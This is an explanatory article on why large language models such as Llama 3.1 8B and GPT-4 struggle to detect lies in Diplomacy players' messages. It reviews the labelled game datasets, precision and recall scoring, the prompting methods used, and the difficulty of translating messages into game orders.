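# Why large language models struggle to judge whether a strategic message is a lie, and whether chain-of-thought prompting helps

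## What counts as a lie in a strategy game, and how detection is scored

Lie detection in strategy games is the task of identifying which of the messages players send one another are meant to be untruthful. Researchers have given this task to human players, to classifiers trained on labelled examples and, since 2023, to large language models, which are trained on large amounts of text and respond to written instructions (prompts). Games are useful for this research because people lie in them willingly and a server can record every message and the moves that followed. The messages studied are strategic, meaning that the sender wants to influence what another player believes or does and may gain from misleading that player.

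Much of the work concerns the board game Diplomacy. In hidden-role games such as Werewolf, secret allegiances assigned at the start determine who has to deceive. Diplomacy has no such allegiances, and a player may be honest with one neighbour and lie to another within the same hour, so players have to judge whether to trust each new message.

### Diplomacy in brief

Diplomacy, which Allan Calhamer completed in 1954, is a war game for seven players on a map of Europe before the First World War. The current rulebook, Renegade Game Studios' *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2023), marks 34 provinces as supply centres. A country may keep one army or fleet for each centre it controls, and the first player to control 18 centres wins. Russia starts with four centres and every other country with three. Chance only affects which country each player gets.

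Each turn begins with negotiation. Players talk in private, in person or by message, and may say anything, and no agreement is binding. Each player then secretly writes an order for each of their units to hold its place, move, support another unit or, if it is a fleet at sea, convoy an army across the water. The players reveal all orders at once, so nobody can react to a betrayal until the turn is over.

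Players need each other because all units have equal strength. An army that attacks another army alone fails, but a second unit can give up its own move to support the attack, and two units beat one. The supporting unit may belong to another player, and a country with only three or four units needs this kind of help to make progress. The support only counts if it matches the move exactly. If Italy promises to support a French army's move into Burgundy but orders something else, the French attack has a strength of one, and France finds out at the same time as the other players.

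Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for HateOffensive*, which documents Diplomacy messages despite its title, includes an exchange between Russia and Turkey from a real game. On the opening turn Russia proposed an alliance. Turkey accepted and suggested that both keep out of the Black Sea, which lies between them. Russia replied, "Sounds good lets call a dmz in the black sea", a dmz being a demilitarised zone. Calhamer (1975), in *Introduction to Diplomacy*, counted such pacts among the best alliances, because they free each party's units for other fronts and a breach of the neutral space does not capture a supply centre at once. But Russia marked both of its messages as lies when sending them, and Turkey marked both as truthful. A year later Turkey was asking Russia to withdraw its fleet from the Black Sea. By autumn 1905 Russia had seven centres and Turkey had none, and Russia wrote to apologise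 for the "stab", the players' word for a sudden attack on an ally.

### Lies, mistakes, broken promises and misleading truths

In one of the rulebook's worked examples, Russia lies to Germany. Germany wants to move an army from Berlin into Prussia and bring a fleet into Berlin behind it. A Russian army is in Prussia, and Russia has told Germany that this army will leave. Russia orders it to hold instead, so neither German unit can move.

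This is a lie because Russia never meant to go. Small changes to the story would remove the lie but leave the German units blocked and the board looking exactly the same. Suppose Russia did mean to leave when it wrote to Germany, then heard from Austria that Germany had designs on Warsaw, and decided to stay. Russia broke a promise, but the message was sincere. Or suppose Russia still meant to leave but mistakenly ordered the army to Moscow, which does not border Prussia. Under the rules, a unit with an impossible order stays where it is, so what Russia told Germany turned out false, though Russia believed it. Finally, suppose Russia wrote only "I have told Austria that Prussia is no use to me", had in fact told Austria so, and left Germany to draw the wrong conclusion. Philosophers call this kind of misleading truth a palter.

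A message can also be a lie even if the sender ends up keeping the promise in it. Russia might promise to leave while planning to stay, then change its mind and leave.

The traditional definition covers most of these cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), to lie is to make a statement to another person that one believes to be false, intending that person to believe it is true. The statement does not have to be false, and the other person does not have to believe it. On this view a palter is an attempt to deceive but not a lie, though some philosophers cited in the entry would count it as one. For a game, the workable definition is that a lie is a message its sender means to be untruthful when sending it.

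Promises that a player has not yet decided whether to keep are still hard to classify, and they are common in Diplomacy. Calhamer described players who agree with everyone before the first move, even where the agreements conflict, and choose which to keep only when they write their orders. Such a player does not believe the promise is false, so the traditional definition does not count it as a lie. Some of the philosophers cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy would, because they hold that asserting something one does not believe to be true is enough for a lie. Neither a human nor a machine could tell from the text of the message whether the promise is a lie.

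### The labelled games

The Diplomacy tests of language models draw largely on twelve online games, published in 2020 in *It Takes Two to Lie*. Peskov, Cheng and colleagues recruited top players and committed beginners, and routed their private messages through a bot on the chat service Discord. The bot held back each message until its sender had marked it as truthful or as a lie. The receiver then marked whether it seemed truthful. All 17,289 messages have a sender label, and according to Hugging Face, fewer than 10% lack a receiver label.

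Peskov and colleagues paid each player at least $40 for finishing a game, added $24 for a win, and gave $10 to whoever told the most lies that others believed. They kept the last prize small so that players wouldn't be tempted to mark every message as a lie. They monitored the games and found no player who marked more than about 20% of messages as lies.

Lies are rare in these games. In *Should I Trust You?*, Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025) counted 842 lies, or 4.9% of all messages. This share, called the base rate, varies a good deal from game to game. It was 4.5% in the nine games that Peskov and colleagues set aside for training classifiers, and it reached 8% in one game.

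Most of the lies are not obviously about troop movements. When Wongkamjan and colleagues sorted them by keyword, 286 contained a word such as "support", "attack" or "convoy". Smaller groups involved feigned loyalty, false excuses or withheld information, and 459 fitted no category. Keyword sorting is crude, but it gives a rough idea of how much deception contains no explicit order. In one exchange, Italy assured Germany that it was being honest because it had sincerely thought of the two of them as partners. Italy marked this message as a lie, while Germany marked it as the truth but then attacked Italy.

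A sender label is valuable because it records the sender's state of mind, which nobody else has access to. It distinguishes a sincere promise from an insincere one even when both lead to the same orders. In a later check of a different collection of games without such labels, Wongkamjan and colleagues had reviewers compare what a sender had committed to with the orders the sender finally submitted. This method finds broken promises, but it counts an honest change of mind as deception and misses lies about anything other than the sender's own moves.

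Sender labels also have weaknesses. Senders had to label each whole message as either true or a lie, although people prefer to admit to degrees of deception. Peskov and colleagues asked players to mark a message as a lie if it mixed truth with falsehood, so the label does not show which part is untrue. In one message marked as a lie, Russia promises to move an army from Ukraine to Galicia and then asks Turkey for support there. The promise can be insincere, but the request is not a statement, so it cannot be a lie on the traditional definition.

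Palters are even harder to classify. Peskov and colleagues defined lying to their players as saying what one knows to be false, but the labelling step asked whether a message was truthful or intended to deceive, and the researchers themselves regarded strategic omissions as deception. A player sending a carefully misleading truth therefore had a reason to choose either label, while neither label fitted a player who had promised something without deciding whether to do it.

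Receivers could be just as unsure what they were labelling. When Germany excused a silence by saying it had been away "brewing lagers", Italy said it would take the joke literally and mark it as a lie, though it doubted that Germany had meant to deceive. But in the printed transcript the joke is labelled "truth", and Germany's next message, a proposal to attack Austria, is labelled "lie". This one joke does no harm, but only 842 of the collection's 17,000 messages are lies, so a few dozen debatable labels would be enough to shift a score.

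### Precision, recall and the trouble with rare lies

A detector, whether a person or a program, flags some messages as lies. Flagged lies are hits, flagged truthful messages are false alarms, and unflagged lies are misses. Four measures use these counts.

- **Precision** is the share of flagged messages that are lies: hits ÷ (hits + false alarms).
- **Recall** is the share of lies that the detector flags: hits ÷ (hits + misses).
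- **Lying-F1** is the harmonic mean of the two: 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). It stays low if either of them is low, so a detector cannot buy a good score by flagging everything.
- **Macro-F1** is the plain average of lying-F1 and the same score worked out for truthful messages.

Accuracy, the share of all messages that a detector labels correctly, is the most familiar measure but the least useful here, because only about 5% of messages in the twelve games are lies.

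| Detector | Flagged | Lies caught | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Lying-F1 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags nothing | 0 | 0 | 95.0% | undefined | 0% | 0 | 0.49 |
| Flags everything | 1,000 | 50 | 5.0% | 5% | 100% | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Flips a coin | 500 | 25 | 50.0% | 5% | 50% | 0.09 | 0.37 |
| Flags 80% of lies and 10% of truthful messages | 135 | 40 | 89.5% | 30% | 80% | 0.43 | 0.69 |

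The detector that labels every message honest has the best accuracy but is worthless, because it catches no lies. The detector in the bottom row has lower accuracy, even though it is eight times as likely to flag a lie as an honest message.

Its precision is also disappointing. Seven flags in ten are false because the base rate of lies is low. The detector flags a tenth of the 950 truthful messages, which makes 95 false alarms, more than twice the 40 hits. If half of the 1,000 messages were lies, the same detector would score 400 hits and 50 false alarms, a precision of 89%, with no improvement in its ability to tell lies from truthful messages. A precision figure from a test set with many lies therefore does not apply to ordinary play, where lies are scarcer.

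Macro-F1 also needs careful interpretation, because truthful messages are so numerous that almost any detector that rarely flags a lie scores above 0.9 on them. Labelling every message truthful already earns a macro-F1 of about 0.49. Lying-F1 is more informative, but it weights precision and recall equally, which not every user would want. Players may accept many false warnings if one missed betrayal would ruin them, but perhaps not if they have to maintain five alliances.

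### How well people do

The receivers' labels provide a low human baseline. Of the 207 lies that Peskov and colleagues tabulated from two held-out test games, the receivers flagged 42, a recall of about 20%. Their lying-F1 was 0.225, which at that recall implies a precision of about 25%, so roughly three in four of the messages they flagged were honest. Random labelling had a lying-F1 of 0.142 on the same games. The receivers' macro-F1 was 0.581, compared with 0.478 for a detector that labels every message truthful.

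The paper also inadvertently shows why accuracy is misleading. The copy on its authors' site reports that humans spotted 93.9% of lies, while the published version reports 88.3%. Neither figure can be right, because people caught only a fifth of the lies. The second is almost certainly accuracy, since recall and lying-F1 imply that the receivers made about 290 mistakes in 2,475 messages, which is 88.3% correct. They would have been right nearly 92% of the time if they had believed every message.

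Banerjee, Zhu and colleagues (2024) report a result consistent with this in *LLMs are Superior Feedback Providers*. They scored the receivers' labels on the 915 messages to and from the winner of one of the test games. The labels had a lying-F1 of 0.247 and a macro-F1 of 0.556, compared with 0.093 and 0.206 for a random baseline. The messages come from the same collection, so this is a check on part of it, not an independent replication.

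People did badly mainly because they believed what they were told, a tendency psychologists call the veracity effect. They missed promises of long-term alliance, elaborate apologies and stories that blamed a third country, but did better with claims they could check by asking someone else. This complicates comparisons with a program that reads a single exchange, because a receiver in the middle of a game has several other conversations to draw on. Peskov and colleagues' best classifier was a neural network trained on the labelled games, which also used earlier messages and the gap in supply centres. It caught 38 of the 207 lies. Only ten of those were among the 42 that people caught, and neither people nor the classifier caught the remaining 137.

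So human receivers set a modest standard for a language model. A model that matches them, with a lying-F1 of about 0.25, could still miss most lies and accuse honest players more often than liars.

### Prompts that ask for reasoning

Experimenters can ask a language model only for a verdict on a message, or they can use chain-of-thought prompting, which tells the model to write out its reasoning before it answers. For instance, the prompt might tell the model to state what the sender has promised, then what the sender would gain by breaking the promise, and then whether the message is a lie. Developers train reasoning models to reason at length before answering, whether or not the prompt asks for it.

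Ordinary models and reasoning models call for different experiments. With an ordinary model, a researcher can run the same messages with and without the chain-of-thought instruction and attribute the difference in lying-F1 to it. A reasoning model still reasons when the instruction is left out, so the same comparison measures only the effect of the extra wording. In both cases, the score depends on whether the final verdict matches the sender's label, so persuasive reasoning that ends in the wrong verdict counts as an error.

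## What happens when a model is asked directly, or asked to compare words with moves

The simplest way to use a language model as a lie detector is to show it a message and ask whether it is a lie. Wongkamjan and colleagues tried this on the labelled Diplomacy games, and also tried having the model compare a player's messages with the moves that player was likely to make. When asked directly, the model flagged almost half of all messages as lies, and its flags were hardly better than random ones. When it made the comparison, it flagged few messages and missed more than nine in ten lies.

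The model was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which Meta released in July 2024. It has eight billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which was small even in 2024, and it is far weaker than the leading models of late 2026. On their project page, Wongkamjan and colleagues describe the tests as zero-shot, meaning that the prompts contained no solved examples. Their paper mentions a "fine-tuned" Llama at one point, but the experiments it describes only involve prompting.

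The test set had 1,000 messages, of which 80 were lies. The researchers write that they sampled these messages without any further selection, but a random draw of 1,000 messages from all twelve games would contain about 49 lies and would almost never contain 80. The sample may have come mostly from the two games that earlier researchers had held out for testing, where about 8% of messages were lies. The higher share of lies makes every detector's precision look better than it would on the full collection.

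### What the model was shown

Both prompts open with the same text, which tells the model to act as an expert assistant to a novice player. The text includes the position of every unit on the board, the messages between the novice and one other player, and a list of predicted orders for that other player.

The predictions came from CICERO, a program Meta published in 2022 that negotiates in English and plays Diplomacy at a human level. Wongkamjan and colleagues used a version of its strategy that ignores the conversation, so the predicted orders are what CICERO would play in the sender's position based on the board alone.

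Both of the prompts that Wongkamjan and colleagues call "language only" baselines gave Llama a forecast of the sender's moves, even the one that asked the direct question. They report no run without the forecast, so their results cannot show how well Llama would have judged the messages alone, or whether the forecast helped or hurt.

The shared instructions also push the model towards comparing messages with moves, since its stated main objective is to check whether the predicted orders fit the messages and the board. An order counts as aligned if its purpose fits what the player has said or what the position calls for. It counts as misaligned if it contradicts the stated strategy, takes needless risks or achieves little. The model is also told to avoid "overly strict judgments".

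The two prompts differ only in the final question, and both ask for a short explanation. For direct judgment, the model labels the other player "Truthful" or "Deceptive". For alignment judgment, it says whether each predicted order is aligned, and a counting rule turns those answers into a verdict. Both methods ask the model to compare orders with messages, but under direct judgment the model also decides what a mismatch means.

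Another problem is that the direct question, as Wongkamjan and colleagues print it, is whether Italy "is being deceptive", whereas the labels apply to single messages. A player who tells one lie may send several honest messages in the same exchange. A model that rightly suspected this player could flag every message, and most of its flags would count as errors. The published scores do not show how often this happened.

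### Direct judgment: almost half of all messages flagged

Under direct judgment, Llama flagged 455 of the 1,000 messages. Wongkamjan and colleagues counted 412 of the flags as false alarms, which leaves 43 lies. That gives a precision of 0.095, so fewer than one flag in ten was right. They report a recall of 0.551. (Strictly, 43 out of 80 is 0.538. The printed figure would fit 43 out of 78, so two lies may have dropped out of the scoring.)

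The model catches more than half of the lies, but flagging the same number of messages at random would catch nearly half. The table compares the two prompts with detectors that use no information.

| Method | Messages flagged | Lies caught | Precision | Recall | Lying-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct judgment | 455 | 43 | 0.095 | 0.551 | 0.161 |
| Random flags, same number | 455 | about 36 | 0.080 | 0.455 | 0.136 |
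| Flag everything | 1,000 | 80 | 0.080 | 1.000 | 0.148 |
| Alignment judgment | 34 | 5 | 0.147 | 0.065 | 0.090 |
| Random flags, same number | 34 | about 3 | 0.080 | 0.034 | 0.048 |

Llama caught about seven more lies than random flagging would be expected to catch. Luck could explain the difference, since about 8% of random draws of 455 messages would contain 43 or more lies. Llama may have picked up a weak signal, but this result does not establish that. The lying-F1 score for direct judgment is barely higher than that of a detector that flags every message.

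Llama's verdicts would have been of little use to a player. In this sample, 8% of messages were lies. The share was 9.5% among messages Llama flagged and about 7% among those it cleared, and neither difference from 8% is large enough to justify trusting or abandoning an ally. In ordinary play, where about 5% of messages are lies, about 6% of flagged messages would be lies, assuming that Llama flagged lies and honest messages at the same rates as in the test.

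Human receivers were much more selective. At a similar base rate, a message they flagged was about three times as likely to be a lie as an average message, compared with 1.2 times for Llama. This comparison is approximate because the humans and the model judged different sets of messages.

Wongkamjan and colleagues examined the false alarms and concluded that Llama relied too heavily on CICERO's predictions. In one honest message, France said that it was supporting a move from the Tyrrhenian Sea into the Western Mediterranean and asked for support in Spain. CICERO predicted, among other things, that a French army in Munich, which was unrelated to the message, would hold. Llama misread this order as an attack on Germany and decided that France had contradicted itself.

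Language models are not always this suspicious. In *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025) asked people to write arguments for given statements and to report what they really believed. A text counted as deceptive if its author had argued against their own belief. The language models they prompted, including the larger ones, labelled most texts truthful. Like Llama in Diplomacy, these models detected deception at close to chance, but their bias was in the opposite direction.

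So the over-flagging in Diplomacy probably comes from something in the task. The predicted orders are a likely cause, since they gave Llama many apparent contradictions. Llama may also have learned from its training text that Diplomacy players betray one another. Running the same prompt without the predicted orders would help distinguish these explanations.

### Alignment judgment, step by step

Wongkamjan and colleagues added alignment judgment because the direct question flagged so many messages. It works as follows.

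1. CICERO predicts one order for each of the sender's units.
2. Llama reads the messages and the board, and labels each predicted order aligned or misaligned.
3. If the number of misaligned orders is at least as large as the number of aligned ones, the message counts as deceptive. A tie therefore counts as deceptive too.

In the paper's notation, *O*ₘ is the number of misaligned orders and *O*ₐ the number of aligned ones, and the method flags a message when *O*ₘ ≥ *O*ₐ. Under the formal definition, a predicted order is aligned only if it is identical to the order that the message proposes for that unit. The prompt is much looser and lets the model accept any order whose purpose fits the player's goals or the needs of the position.

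This difference can change the verdict, as the example printed in the paper shows. Italy has asked Austria to support the landing of an Italian army in Greece, and has offered to help Austria into Bulgaria afterwards. Austria answers that it trusts Italy enough to move its fleet out of Trieste, one of Austria's home supply centres. CICERO predicts these four orders for Italy:

- The army in Tunis travels by sea to Albania.
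- The fleet in the Ionian Sea convoys that army.
- The fleet in Naples moves to the Tyrrhenian Sea.
- The army in Venice moves to Trieste.

The last of these is an attack on Austria. Under a strict reading, the first two orders also conflict with the messages, because Italy spoke of landing in Greece, not Albania. That makes at least three misaligned orders out of four, and the method flags Italy as deceptive.

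A lenient reader could reach the opposite verdict from the same information. Albania borders Greece, so a landing there could serve the campaign Italy described, and the first two orders would count as aligned. The Naples fleet is moving to guard against France, whose intentions Italy had complained about, so that order would also count as aligned. With three aligned orders and only the attack on Trieste misaligned, the reader would judge Italy truthful, even though that attack is the betrayal Austria needs to know about.

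The rule gives every order equal weight, so it can miss a stab that takes only one or two units while the rest of the army moves as usual. The larger the country, the more easily ordinary moves outnumber the treacherous ones. A player with ten units could send four against an ally without triggering the rule.

The guidelines may also have led Llama to excuse betrayals. They allow an order to count as aligned if the position calls for it, and CICERO's predictions are meant to be strong moves. Taking an undefended centre from an ally is often a strong move, so a model that followed the guidelines literally could approve all of Italy's orders, including the attack on Trieste.

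### Five lies caught, give or take

Alignment judgment had a precision of 0.147 and a recall of 0.065, which is consistent with 34 flagged messages, five of them lies. The recall matches five out of 77 lies slightly better than five out of 80, so here too a few lies may be missing from the scoring. Llama must have accepted most of the predicted orders for nearly every message, or the rule would have flagged far more messages.

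This precision is about one and a half times that of direct judgment, but it is based on only five correctly flagged lies, a very small number for a comparison. A standard 95% confidence interval, the range of true values reasonably compatible with the result, runs from about 6% to 30% for precision and from about 3% to 14% for recall. The range for precision includes both the 9.5% of direct judgment and the 8% of random flagging. Flagging 34 messages at random would catch five or more lies about one time in eight.

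The true uncertainty is probably larger still, because the calculation treats each message as a separate case, although messages in the same exchange share a board, a history and a set of predicted orders. The precision also depends on the senders' labels. If two of the five senders had marked their messages as truthful, as could easily happen with a half-meant promise, the precision would have been 9%. The test does show with some confidence that the method missed the great majority of lies.

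Wongkamjan and colleagues analysed only the errors of direct judgment, on the grounds that both prompts gave similar results. Both scored badly, but they made different kinds of error, and a player might tolerate one and not the other. Direct judgment raised 412 false alarms and missed about half of the lies, while alignment judgment raised 29 false alarms and missed nearly all of the lies.

The cut-off is partly responsible for this. Flagging a message whenever even one order was misaligned would have caught at least as many lies, but with more false alarms. The researchers report only one cut-off, so it is unclear whether Llama's judgments of individual orders contained useful information that the counting rule discarded.

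### Messages without lie labels

Wongkamjan and colleagues then tried both prompts on messages from a much larger collection, which Meta had assembled from the website webDiplomacy. It holds 40,000 games and 13 million messages from humans and CICERO. The senders did not mark which messages were lies, so "deception" here means a broken promise, which reviewers identified from the players' final orders.

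The direct prompt flagged 41.3% of the messages, close to its rate on the labelled games. The reviewers could not check that many, so its precision is unknown. If 5% of the messages were deceptive, its precision would be at most about 12%, even if the prompt had caught all of them.

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), an earlier study led by Wongkamjan, provides a rough comparison from other games in which people played alongside CICERO. The human players marked 318 of the 7,395 messages they sent (4.3%) as lies. They thought that 14.4% of the messages they received from CICERO and 7.1% of those from other humans were lies. The direct prompt's flag rate was almost ten times the rate at which players admitted lying and about three times the rate at which they suspected CICERO.

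Alignment judgment flagged 6.6% of the messages in Meta's collection, and the reviewers agreed with 28.2% of those flags. CTRL-D, a detector that Wongkamjan and colleagues had trained for the task, flagged 1.4% of the messages with a precision of 72.7%.

A precision of 28.2% is almost twice what alignment judgment achieved on the labelled games. This does not show that the method detects lies better in ordinary online play, because the reviewers used a standard that resembles the method. Alignment judgment compares a player's promises with predicted orders, and the reviewers compared them with the final orders. When CICERO predicted the orders correctly, the two comparisons were nearly the same. A flagged promise that the player made honestly but later broke would count as a correct detection in the online games, but as a false alarm in the labelled games.

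The standard for lying can change who looks dishonest. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, people suspected CICERO of lying more often than they suspected one another, but the researchers detected more broken commitments from humans than from CICERO.

The test on Meta's games also leaves recall unknown, since the reviewers only checked messages that a detector had flagged. Knowing that a message had been flagged may have made them more likely to see deception in it. The paper does not give the number of messages reviewed, so readers cannot calculate a margin of error for the 28.2%.

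Three of the reviewed messages illustrate what the comparison could and could not catch. In one, Austria offered to support another player into Kiel in exchange for help in Bulgaria, but did not give that support. In another, Germany announced that its army in Kiel would go to Munich and its army in Munich to Bohemia. Alignment judgment caught both. It missed a message in which Russia described a convoy from Norway and offered to pull its units back if Austria left Serbia. Three cases are too few to establish a pattern, but the two messages it caught describe specific moves that could be compared with CICERO's list, while much of Russia's message concerns what Russia would do after Austria had acted.

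### GPT-3 and GPT-4 in 2023

Banerjee and colleagues ran older tests, now mainly of historical interest, but they used larger models and got somewhat better results. They tested OpenAI's GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) in January 2023 and GPT-4 in June 2023. These plain zero-shot tests were a baseline for a method in which a model revises its answers after receiving feedback. The method raised the scores.

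The researchers tested the model on the same 915 messages they had used to score the human receivers. They divided the messages into 102 conversations, each containing messages that two players had exchanged in a single season, and gave the model one conversation at a time. The prompt began with a short description of Diplomacy as a game in which countries make and break alliances "by lying tactfully". The researchers then described the board, listed the conversation as numbered messages and asked, "Which message numbers are lies?" They also asked the model to give reasons. A simple program extracted the message numbers from its answer.

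According to the appendix, the description of the board included the orders every country submitted at the end of the season and whether each one succeeded. No receiver could have had this information. GPT-3 and GPT-4 could therefore see what Italy had done, and did not have to predict whether it would keep its promise.

GPT-3 did use this information, but it sometimes misunderstood the conversation. In spring 1902, France and England agreed to spread a false story about Russia's plans. France then wrote, with a wink, that Russia was moving to Silesia. GPT-3 flagged the message because the Russian army in Warsaw had orders to stay where it was, and concluded that France was trying to mislead England. An expert player who reviewed the answer agreed that the message looked like a lie, but noted that England was part of the plan and that the intended victim was Germany.

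Banerjee and colleagues show the zero-shot scores in a chart without printing the numbers, but they state the percentages by which two later variants beat GPT-4 and the human receivers. Working back from either variant gives GPT-4 a lying-F1 of about 0.22 and a macro-F1 of about 0.565. The paper describes GPT-3's performance as similar. The table compares GPT-4's scores with others for the same messages, including those of an LSTM trained by Peskov and colleagues. An LSTM is an older type of neural network that processes text in sequence.

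| Detector | What it had to go on | Lying-F1 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | Nothing | 0.093 | 0.206 |
| GPT-4, zero-shot | The conversation, the board and the submitted orders | about 0.22 | about 0.565 |
| Human receivers | Everything they knew when the message arrived | 0.247 | 0.556 |
| Trained LSTM | The message and earlier ones | 0.318 | 0.607 |

GPT-4 scored more than twice as high as chance but only roughly matched the human receivers, who had to judge each message before anyone's orders were known. The receivers had advantages of their own, such as conversations with the other five players, but GPT-4 could see the orders, which should have made false promises much easier to spot. It also scored well below the trained network, which had no access to the orders.

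These scores rest on few lies. The chance score implies that about 45 of the 915 messages were lies, all from one player's correspondence in one game. Banerjee and colleagues ran GPT-4 five times, but their error bars cover only the variation between runs on the same messages, not how much the result might have changed with another game or another winner. The LSTM's scores suggest that this matters, since a closely related network has a lying-F1 of only 0.207 in the comparison by Wongkamjan and colleagues.

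GPT-4 scored 0.22, compared with 0.161 for Llama's direct judgment, and its lead over chance was much larger. A detector that flags everything would score about 0.09 on Banerjee and colleagues' messages, which GPT-4 judged, and 0.148 on those of Wongkamjan and colleagues, which Llama judged. This doesn't establish that a bigger model is better at detecting lies, because the two tests also differed in other ways. GPT-4 saw the real orders, while Llama saw predictions, and GPT-4 picked lies out of a whole conversation, while Llama judged one message at a time. Either difference could account for part of the gap, and no experiment has separated them.

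### No rerun on newer models

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published results for either test on a model from 2025 or 2026. The scores are for GPT-3 and GPT-4 as they were in 2023 and a small Llama model from 2024. Language models have improved since then, so these scores are a poor guide to how well a current model would do.

Researchers have continued to use the labelled games to study other questions. In *PU-Lie*, Kuwar, Maurya and colleagues (2025) trained a small classifier on the lie labels instead of prompting a large language model. The classifier reached a macro-F1 of 0.60.

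The closest evidence on prompting comes from *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025), which tested three small models, including the same Llama 3.1 8B, on 128 messages from the labelled games. The models had to identify eight negotiating tactics, such as apologising, paying a compliment, reassuring the other player or discussing a move. When given only a bare question, they agreed poorly with three expert annotators. Detailed instructions improved agreement, and adding examples brought the largest gains. The best model was Qwen3-8B, from 2025, which was given both detailed instructions and examples.

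This result suggests that Llama's failure with lies was not simply a failure to follow how Diplomacy players talk. It also suggests that prompt wording can matter a great deal. The prompts of Wongkamjan and colleagues contained no examples, so a better prompt might have produced better scores. But an apology is visible in the text, so an example can show a model what to look for, while the text may contain no sign of whether the apology is sincere.

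*Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) had newer models, including Kimi-K2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, play Diplomacy themselves, then used language models to check the players' promises against their orders. It found that immediate neighbours betrayed each other more often and that models tended to make promises that were easy to keep. Because it had no human lie labels, it measures whether players kept their promises but cannot show whether a model can recognise an insincere one. *Looking Into The Past* (2026) examines deception in individual messages, but in the hidden-role game Avalon.

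Rerunning the Diplomacy tests would not be difficult, since the labelled messages and the prompts are public. The most informative version would test one current model on the same messages with the conversation alone, with CICERO's predictions added, and with the submitted orders instead of the predictions. If the model did badly even with the submitted orders, poor predictions could not be the whole explanation. If it did well with those orders but badly with CICERO's predictions, the predictions would be the likely problem.

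## Why it is hard to turn a message into moves

To check a message against a player's orders, a reader must first work out which orders the message is about. A Diplomacy player might write "help me into Greece", while the game server records "A SER S A TUN - GRE", meaning that the army in Serbia supports the army from Tunis into Greece. A proposal rewritten as explicit orders that a program can compare or evaluate is called a logical form. Under alignment judgment, Llama had to do this rewriting without outputting the result, so its scores do not show how often it got this step wrong.

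### How much a message leaves open

Turning a message into moves is trivial in some games. *When Agents Lie* (2026) studied games with very few options, in which language models announce a move and then choose one. In one of them, Diners, a model announces CHEAP or EXPENSIVE and then plays one of the two, so a program can find a broken commitment by comparing two words.

In Diplomacy, a player's move for the turn consists of one order for every unit. The set of possible moves, called the player's action space, is enormous even in no-press Diplomacy, the variant without messages. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020) gives an average of 26 valid orders per unit. A player with four units therefore has about 457,000 (26⁴) combinations to choose from, while a chess player has fewer than 100 legal moves. A player with 17 units, the most anyone can have without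 winning, has about 10²⁴ combinations. Anthony, Eccles and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration*, estimated from human games that the seven players together have between 10²¹ and 10⁶⁴ legal combinations in a single turn.

A message rarely specifies just one of these combinations. If a player with four units promises what two of them will do, about 26², or 676, combinations still fit the promise, and some may include an attack on the recipient. The logical form describes only part of the sender's move, so anyone who compares it with a full set of orders has to decide how to treat the units it leaves out.

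Small errors in translating a message into moves also matter, because a support order only counts if it matches the move exactly. If the translation has Albania instead of Greece, a promise the player kept will look broken.

### What players leave unsaid

Part of the difficulty is that players use abbreviations and slang. In one of the labelled games, Russia lied to Turkey, writing "I will move Moscow into War, with Sil supporting". "War" is Warsaw, "Sil" is Silesia, and "Moscow" means the army there. In another lie, evidently written to Turkey, a player offers to "tap" Greece and the Aegean Sea, which means attacking them without expecting to get in, usually to disrupt a support order. The player also tells Turkey what to do in Constantinople, Bulgaria, the Black Sea and Armenia, and says they are heading for Trieste. A program could translate most of this, but a tap and a serious attack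 are written as the same order.

Players also leave out what the other person can see on the map. In one message England tells Germany that it can take St Petersburg from Russia if it is in Sweden, and adds, "I will support you there." England does not say which unit will give the support or which German unit will receive it. Human annotators worked out from the board that an English fleet in Norway would support a German fleet moving into Sweden from the Skagerrak, the neighboring strait.

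Conditional messages are harder to translate, because an order cannot contain an "if". One player wrote, "I can move on Picardy, but only if you move on Belgium." If the other player does not move on Belgium, the sender can order anything without breaking the promise. A faithful translation has to record both moves and the link between them, and a program must check what the receiver did before it can judge the sender.

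A promise not to do something has no matching order either. When Austria assured Italy that it would not attack, it ruled out a few orders and allowed all the others. People may disagree about what such a promise covers. *Democratizing Diplomacy* had its automated judge consider whether a player had supported someone else's attack, though a more literal reading of the promise might allow such support.

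Claims about third parties can be misleading even when they translate cleanly into moves. In spring 1902, France told England that Germany had offered to send its fleet from Holland to the North Sea if France left Munich. France added that Germany was probably lying, but France was the one lying. The message describes a clear German order, but comparing it with Germany's actual orders can't show whether France lied, because France's claim was about what Germany had said. When Banerjee and colleagues had GPT-4 review GPT-3's answers in June 2023, GPT-4 suspected this message, but only because the fleet in Holland had tried to enter Belgium instead. Germany could have ordered the same move after making the offer insincerely.

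One way around these problems is to translate messages more coarsely. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, OpenAI's GPT-4o sorted promises into four types (defence, offence, neutrality and support) instead of converting them into orders. A second instance of GPT-4o then judged whether the player's orders had kept the promises. The researchers checked 50 messages by running the model at three randomness settings. The runs agreed 84% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.5, which is moderate agreement after allowing for chance. Since this is one model agreeing with itself, it gives little indication of how often the judgments were right.

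### Italy's request to Austria

Wongkamjan and colleagues wrote a prompt for Llama that includes an exchange between Italy and Austria short enough to translate into moves by hand. CICERO expected a convoy from Tunis to Albania, a fleet move out of Naples and an attack on Trieste from Venice. A reader has to work out what Italy had proposed before comparing this forecast with the messages.

Italy wrote that Turkey would probably block it in "EAS", the Eastern Mediterranean, and asked whether Austria would "support me into Greece (via convoy)". It named no units. Italy had armies in Venice and Tunis, and only the one in Tunis was next to a sea where an Italian fleet could carry it. Austria's only unit bordering Greece was its army in Serbia. The proposal therefore becomes three orders:

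- Italy's army in Tunis moves to Greece by convoy.
- Italy's fleet in the Ionian Sea convoys it.
- Austria's army in Serbia supports the landing.

Italy also offered to support Austria into Bulgaria "from there", meaning from Greece. The army would have to reach Greece first, so no order from this turn could confirm or contradict the offer.

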